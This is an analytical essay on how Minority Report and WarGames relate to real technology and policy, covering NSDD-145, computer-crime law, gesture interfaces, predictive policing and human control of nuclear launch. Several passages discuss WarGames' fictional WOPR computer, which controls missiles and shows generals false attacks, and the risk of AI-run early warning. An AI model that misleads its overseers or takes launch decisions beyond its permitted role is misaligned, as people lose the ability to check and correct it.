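In *Minority Report*, scanners read people's eyes in shops and on trains, and small spider-like robots search a building and identify everyone in it. Anderton pays a surgeon to replace his eyes, and a clothes shop then greets him as Mr Yakamoto. The machines usually identify people correctly, but their owners make ordinary mistakes, such as failing to cancel Anderton's access to police headquarters, which lets him back in with one of his old eyes. Lanier, who suggested the trick, says real scanners could already tell whether an eye was alive.

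### A hopeful vision and a frightening film

The designers wanted to escape the influence of two older films. Belker told Salon that *Blade Runner* (1982) had set the pattern for dark science fiction, and that the team consciously tried to show a bright future in which people had solved many problems. McDowell had *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) in mind when he argued for transparent screens. The displays in that film now look like they are from 1968, and he hoped his would age better. Spielberg agreed, although his team had to add every image afterwards at considerable cost.

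Schwartz wanted the future to grow out of the present, which is why the film's city has old terraces. He told Williams that people should not see the future "as a distinctly different place". Coupland argued similarly in a Cinema.com interview titled *Minority Report* that people will still live in ranch houses in a hundred years, even if art departments would like to build something grander.

Schwartz told Salesforce that the team wanted people who saw new technology ten years after the film came out to say "that's just like" *Minority Report*, and he thinks they succeeded. People do make that comparison, but it meets his goal whether they are delighted by a gesture screen or dread a camera that identifies them. One of his two examples, personalised advertising, pesters the hero throughout the film. Underkoffler told Salon that in the film's world only the rich could afford to avoid the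 advertisements.

The experts at the meeting were optimistic. Green Left quotes Spielberg as saying he was fascinated by "how positive some of those views were". Underkoffler, who worked from a transcript of the meeting, noticed a utopian tone, which is understandable given that it took place in 1999, at the height of the internet boom. He told MIT News that the finished film was "much grayer and more ambiguous than what was originally there".

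Lanier was disappointed by the change. He had presented many ideas for information technology, and "the least noble of these were the only ones that stuck". The people in the film are either consumers who put up with the advertisements or police officers with impressive equipment, and nobody makes anything for anyone else. Lanier blames Hollywood, which he thinks fears interactive media because it would lose both creative control and its business model. He admits that the future he wants is also hard to describe, since people are still inventing it.

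A simpler reason is probably that Dick's story is about a man running from a system he used to trust, so the audience sees most of the technology while it is being used to hunt him. The film might have been equally frightening with more cheerful gadgets, since even the scanner that helps a shop sell clothes also lets the police find Anderton.

Underkoffler told Salon that in the film, advertisers build the surveillance and then pass information to the police. He worried that the reverse would happen in the real world after the attacks of September 2001. People would accept face recognition at airports for security, and governments would later sell the data to companies.

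### What Schwartz has done with the film since

Schwartz calls "fear of the future" one of the worst problems of the present, according to Open Culture. At Salesforce, he has tried again to make something hopeful. In September 2023 his team, inspired by the 1999 meeting, interviewed science fiction writers and ethicists, and worked with filmmakers on a short film, *Salesforce 2030*. Its heroine, Jordan, gets more messages than she can handle as her business grows. In the part of the film set in the future, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for her, do much of the work under a "chief of staff" agent that sets priorities. The director says "the hero of the story is technology", but adds that it should leave Jordan more time for the people she cares about.

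*Salesforce 2030* is partly an advertisement, because Salesforce sells AI agents. Kirby's phrase "pre-product placement" fits it. Salesforce's main business is software for keeping track of customers, so Schwartz also has a stake in how people feel about personalised advertising. He was optimistic long before he joined the company, so this doesn't make his optimism insincere, but he is not a neutral judge of whether people should welcome agents.

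In a 2024 podcast, Ask More of AI's *From 'Minority Report' to Consumer Agents*, Schwartz urged leaders to design friction into the experiences they offer. Yet the description of his talk *What are the greatest opportunities AI will deliver in our future?* promises an AI assistant that will "take the friction out of life". He might reconcile the two by saying that an agent should handle small things quietly and stop before large ones. *2025 could be the year when AI agents take wing, says futurist* (Khanna, 2025) reports that an airline's agent rebooked Schwartz's flight within seconds, and few people would want friction there. Precrime badly needs friction because it takes less than an hour to go from a vision to a life sentence.

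Schwartz prefers to cite *WarGames* when he talks about human control. At a Salesforce conference in 2024, he told his colleague Asseo in *The State of AI* that agents would soon be everywhere, working in the background so that "you don't have to think about it", but that people would need to stay in the loop for quite some time. He gave the example of the scene in which Falken tells the general that the missiles on the screen are a hallucination. He called *WarGames* one of the films "that I helped write", though Lasker gives him less credit. *Minority Report* would have been a harder test of his view, because Precrime has humans in the loop and still imprisons the wrong people.

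In 2025 Schwartz told Inside CVC's *AI, Uncertainty, and the Future of Work* that AI was the largest technological change of his lifetime. He thinks regulators would probably fail if they tried to control AI's inner workings. He would rather have companies disclose how and why they train their systems, and have rules for particular uses with large consequences. He also expects a new profession of "trust accountants", who would inspect the training data and check that the AI functions properly. That is a good idea. At Precrime, an outside inspector with access to the deleted visions could have found both the minority reports and Burgess's murder.

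In that conversation, Schwartz described a habit that recalls the film, though he didn't mention it. To plan a move to renewable energy, he gave the same data to three AI systems. Their similar answers made him "pretty confident" about much of the plan, and he reckoned he had saved two full days of work. Precrime also takes agreement among its three precogs as a reason for confidence, and all three agreed about Anderton. AI systems that have learned from much of the same material can easily share a mistake. Schwartz, an engineer with years of experience in energy analysis, could at least check the plans against what he knew, while Precrime's witnesses had only the visions.

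## What did the two films change in policy, technology and public ideas about AI?

*WarGames* had a better documented effect on government than *Minority Report*, partly because one of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, knew the president. When Lasker was a boy, Ronald and Nancy Reagan used to come to his parents' house for dinner on Saturdays. Shortly before the film opened, he arranged through Mrs Reagan for it to be screened at Camp David, the presidential retreat.

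### From Camp David to NSDD-145

Reagan watched WarGames on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after its release. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, told MEL Magazine that nobody spoke at the end until Mrs Reagan asked whether it could really happen. At a White House meeting on 8 June, Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, much the same question.

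According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Vessey's staff sent the question to Donald Latham, who ran the Pentagon's command and communications policy and had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think". Kaplan says the question led to a string of memos, studies and working groups that ended in National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

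*WarGames* raises a broader problem than the one Reagan asked about, because the military in the film has also given the computer control of the missiles. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) quotes Kaplan's version, in which Reagan asks whether something like the film could happen and whether someone could "break into our most sensitive computers". Latham's answer was also about break-ins. Nobody in Kaplan's account asks whether a machine should be able to launch missiles by itself.

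The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), addresses the same narrower problem. It warns that foreign nations, terrorists and criminals can intercept messages and get into computers without permission. It set up a committee to write security rules and gave the NSA's director authority over standards. The released text, which is missing at least one paragraph, does not mention nuclear weapons or machines in command. David Scott Lewis, the hacker who advised the writers of *WarGames*, believes that Reagan's viewing of the film led to more humans in the loop, but the released text does not order that.

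A CIA routing sheet attached to an earlier draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), shows that a working group first met on 29 August 1983, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, which fits the timing in Kaplan's story. But the group's task was to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and the sheet doesn't mention the film. The sheet's author says that adding computers "significantly changes the scope", and that the NSA's role was controversial. The film may well have made officials hurry, or persuaded them to include computers, but they already had a policy to revise.

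Retellings have also embellished the story. In Kaplan's book, Reagan asks a question, but in *Fred Kaplan Discusses Cyber Warfare Secrecy*, the Modern War Institute's summary of a talk at West Point, he "ordered" his advisers to investigate. MEL Magazine says privacy concerns prevented the directive's committee from forming, but this is probably wrong, since the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) is a numbered policy issued in the committee's series. Congress did later limit the NSA's power over civilian computers.

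Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He says Reagan watched them for entertainment and had formed his views long before, though he allows that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's wish to rid the world of nuclear weapons. His view doesn't contradict Kaplan's claim, which is about computer security. Reagan's diary suggests that films could at least affect his mood, but not that they changed his policy. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed".

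### Congress and the hackers

Congress had been working on computer crime before *WarGames* came out. In September 1982, the House Subcommittee on Civil and Constitutional Rights held a hearing on a bill sponsored by Congressman Bill Nelson (*Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981*, 1982). A year later, after the film's release, Nelson questioned a teenage hacker at another hearing.

The hacker was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a Wisconsin group that had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and elsewhere. Kalat, in *Nervous System*, calls their break-in the immediate cause of the hearings. The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials' *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) records that members watched a short *WarGames* clip illustrating how easily an outsider could get into a computer. Patrick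 told them that hackers had created a Los Alamos account named "Joshua", after the film's password. When Nelson asked when he had first doubted that what he was doing was right, Patrick said it was when the FBI came to his door.

Los Alamos had never changed a password printed in the manufacturer's manual. Patrick thought common sense would stop most intrusions without expensive equipment. Willis Ware, who had told the film's writers how their hero might get in, testified in October and proposed that computers disconnect anyone who failed to log in after a few attempts. The subcommittee also concluded that the greatest threat came from people with permission to use a system, despite the media's attention to hackers, so the lawmakers who watched the clip didn't simply adopt the film's view of the danger.

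The law followed in October 1984. Berris (2020), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, a report for Congress, lists three offences in the first federal computer-crime act:

- getting national security information through unauthorised access to a computer
- getting financial information in the same way
- trespassing in a government computer and using, changing, destroying or disclosing information on it

Prosecutors found the act hard to use, and in 1986 Congress rewrote much of it. The new version covered trading in passwords, damaging computers, and breaking in with intent to defraud. Much of today's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act comes from that amendment.

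Berris notes that the House report on the 1984 bill refers to *WarGames* when it explains why a law was needed, which is good evidence that the film helped lawmakers make their case. New America goes further, saying that the answer to Reagan's question led to the law. But Berris traces congressional interest back to the 1970s, and the 414s would have given Congress a reason to act even without a film. *WarGames* probably made the law easier to pass, and perhaps quicker, but Congress would very likely have passed such a law without it.

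### Human control of nuclear launch in 2026

Policy on the warning in WarGames about machines in command developed separately and more slowly. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle.

In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which, according to a UN account of the session, demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained. Three of those opponents had already accepted the principle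 of human control, so opposing the resolution didn't mean supporting automatic launch. But General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and this one lacks the support of the countries with the most warheads.

A promise that a person will make the final decision also does not address the problem in *WarGames*, where the generals could see only what WOPR showed them. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could change how they process, verify and present information. Better verification would make a false alarm less likely to reach a president. But if the same AI both detects missiles and checks the detection, the president would have no independent way to catch its mistakes.

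The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore argues that countries must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned in September 2026 that AI was being integrated although work on safeguards had not begun, and called for a review in every nuclear-armed country.

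### Did anyone want the gesture screen?

*Minority Report* is a good test of Kirby's idea of the diegetic prototype, a fictional device that makes people want a real one. John Underkoffler based the film's gestures partly on his earlier research, so the technology didn't originate with the film. He told Kirby that he approached the screen version "as if it were an R&D thing".

After Minority Report, the defence contractor Raytheon hired Underkoffler to work on a real version of the film's gesture interface. In 2006 he helped to found Oblong Industries, which built a system called g-speak. Its early users wore gloves and moved images around large screens, much as Tom Cruise does in the film. This is close to what Kirby's concept predicts.

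Other companies mainly used the film to describe their products. At the 2007 launch of Microsoft's Surface, a table with a touch screen, a representative promised that it would "feel like *Minority Report*". In 2010 Microsoft released Kinect, a camera that let people control games by moving their bodies, and programmers, including students at MIT, soon used it to imitate the film's interface. Hewlett-Packard said that the film had motivated its research on cloud computing, although the film shows nothing obviously like it. Such remarks are weak evidence of influence, because a company can mention a famous film even if its engineers didn't have it in mind.

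Few people now work the way Cruise's character does. Kinect sold millions, but Microsoft stopped making it in 2017. Oblong's main product became a system for sharing screens in meeting rooms, which people could control with a wand. Holding both arms in the air is tiring, and a mouse is more precise. Swipes and pinches did spread, but on phone touchscreens. Apple's Vision Pro headset, released in 2024, does read gestures in the air, but users select things by looking at them and pinching their fingers, which they can do with their hands in their lap.

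*Minority Report* helped get a prototype gesture interface funded, but it couldn't make the product convenient. An office worker would have to perform the gestures all day, while Tom Cruise only had to do so for a few minutes at a time.

### Predicting places and predicting people

Journalists often compare *Minority Report* with predictive policing, the use of data to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. The comparison fits tools that score people much better than tools that predict places, which police use to decide which streets to patrol. Scoring people puts named individuals under suspicion, as Precrime does.

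PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, was the best-known tool for predicting where crime would happen. It used past crime reports to mark small boxes on a map, each about 500 feet across, for officers to visit during a shift. Mohler and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, compared its predictions with those of police analysts in Los Angeles. On randomly chosen days, officers got the software's boxes instead of the analysts'. Patrols that followed the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those that followed the analysts had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, though random assignment makes it harder for researchers to bias the result.

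The results were much less impressive in Plainfield, New Jersey, where fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions the software made in 2018 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, according to a 2023 analysis by The Markup, a news organisation. These results can both be right, because crime in any one small box during any one shift is so rare that even a useful map will be wrong nearly every time. The Markup's figure shows that an officer shouldn't expect to find a crime in the box, or treat a person standing there as a suspect. It doesn't measure whether the patrols prevented anything, and the Plainfield police said they seldom used the predictions.

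From 2013, Chicago police scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting and kept a Strategic Subject List of those at highest risk. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put into Practice*, followed the 426 people on an early version. They were no more or less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects after a crime. Chicago stopped using it in 2019.

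### What a tool that is 99% right would do

The precogs' predictions in *Minority Report* are almost never wrong. A real tool for predicting murder would have to find a few killers in a very large population, and an example with made-up numbers shows how hard that is.

Suppose 100 people in a city of 1,000,000 will kill someone, and a tool correctly classifies 99% of future killers and 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100 killers, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999.

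| | Will kill | Will not kill |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

The tool flags 10,098 people in total, and under 1% of them are future killers. If the police arrested everyone it flagged, they would imprison about 100 harmless people for each killer. For even half of the flagged people to be future killers, the tool could wrongly flag only one harmless person in 10,000, and no police department has a tool close to that accurate.

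Most of the people on a real prediction tool's list would never have picked up a gun. Minority Report leaves this problem out by making foresight nearly perfect, so its audience can argue about the more dramatic question of whether John Anderton is free to choose not to shoot.

The same tool would be more useful if the police scored a narrower group instead of a whole city. If they could narrow the search to 10,000 people who included all 100 future killers, the tool would wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, and half the people on its list would be future killers. This is why researchers start with people who have criminal records. But the police couldn't pick such a group in practice, because many killers have no record of violence, and no real tool is right 99% of the time.

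The harm done by a wrong prediction also depends on what the police do with the list. Offering counselling or a job to somebody who would never have killed anyone does little harm, while sending them to prison does enormous harm. A tool far too inaccurate for Precrime might be good enough to decide who gets help, as long as its list doesn't become a list of suspects, as Chicago's seems to have done.

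### The law and current practice

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice had been working on the Homicide Prediction Project, which it had since renamed "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". Researchers used police and government data on at least 100,000 people to look for characteristics that raise the risk of killing. Statewatch said the data included people with no convictions, and sensitive details such as self-harm and domestic abuse. The ministry replied that the project was only research, used data on people with at least one conviction, and might improve the risk assessments that probation officers already make.

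American practice varies by place. Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office scored residents and repeatedly sent deputies to the homes of those it thought likely to offend. It settled a lawsuit in 2024 and admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights. In 2026, 404 Media reported that a federal team in the Department of Homeland Security was analysing Americans' financial data and passing leads to local police, who then found a pretext to stop the suspect's car. Unlike Precrime, that team looks for crimes people may already have committed, but the driver isn't told about the prediction and so can't dispute it.

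Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the system relies solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime using objective, verifiable facts, and it generally doesn't cover tools that predict where crimes will happen. The word "solely" could let a police force avoid the ban by adding one relevant fact to a profile, or by having an officer approve whatever the system suggests, much as witnesses approve each Precrime case in Minority Report.

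Critics object that police data reflects where officers have looked as well as where crime happens. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran a published version of PredPol's method on drug arrests in Oakland. The method would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. New arrests in the targeted districts would then seem to confirm the prediction. Defenders answer that officers without software have the same biases and leave fewer records to check. In a 2018 study of the Los Angeles trial, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days with and without the software.

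That is reassuring about the software, but less so about the police, because both sets of arrests could be equally biased. The critics' argument is strongest for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, and weaker for burglaries, which victims report. There is a reasonable case for trying such tools on burglary, but a much weaker one for scoring people by name, given how Chicago's list worked out.

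### What the public took from the films

Mandel cites the media scholar Stephanie Schulte, who calls the press response to *WarGames* a "media panic" and says that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could happen. The film also gave the public a picture of the hacker as a clever young man alone in his bedroom. Lewis credits it with inspiring DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference that still sometimes shows the film.

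In *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, smoliva quotes the critic Roger Ebert, who warned in his 1983 review of *WarGames* that one of these "sublimely confident thinking machines" would sooner or later blow everyone up. Ebert's focus on the machines rather than hackers is closer to today's worries about AI, but it had much less effect on the law than the fear of teenagers with modems.

The effect of such films on public beliefs about AI is difficult to measure. In *"Scary Robots"*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) showed 1,078 people in Britain descriptions of eight common hopes and fears about AI, such as easier lives or a robot uprising. Only two of the eight produced more excitement than concern. The survey does not show whether people's concerns came from films.

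Young and Carpenter (2018) came closer in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, a survey experiment on "killer robots" with American respondents. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but people who already distrust such machines may be more likely to watch those films. Neither study isolates the effect of *WarGames* or *Minority Report*, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Researchers would now struggle to find people who haven't already picked up both films' ideas elsewhere.

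The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI and nuclear weapons, has credited *WarGames* with helping to reduce the risk of nuclear war. It gave its 2023 Future of Life Award to Lasker and Walter Parkes, together with people behind *The Day After*. That credit is generous, since the clearest evidence of the film's influence concerns passwords and unauthorized access to computers.
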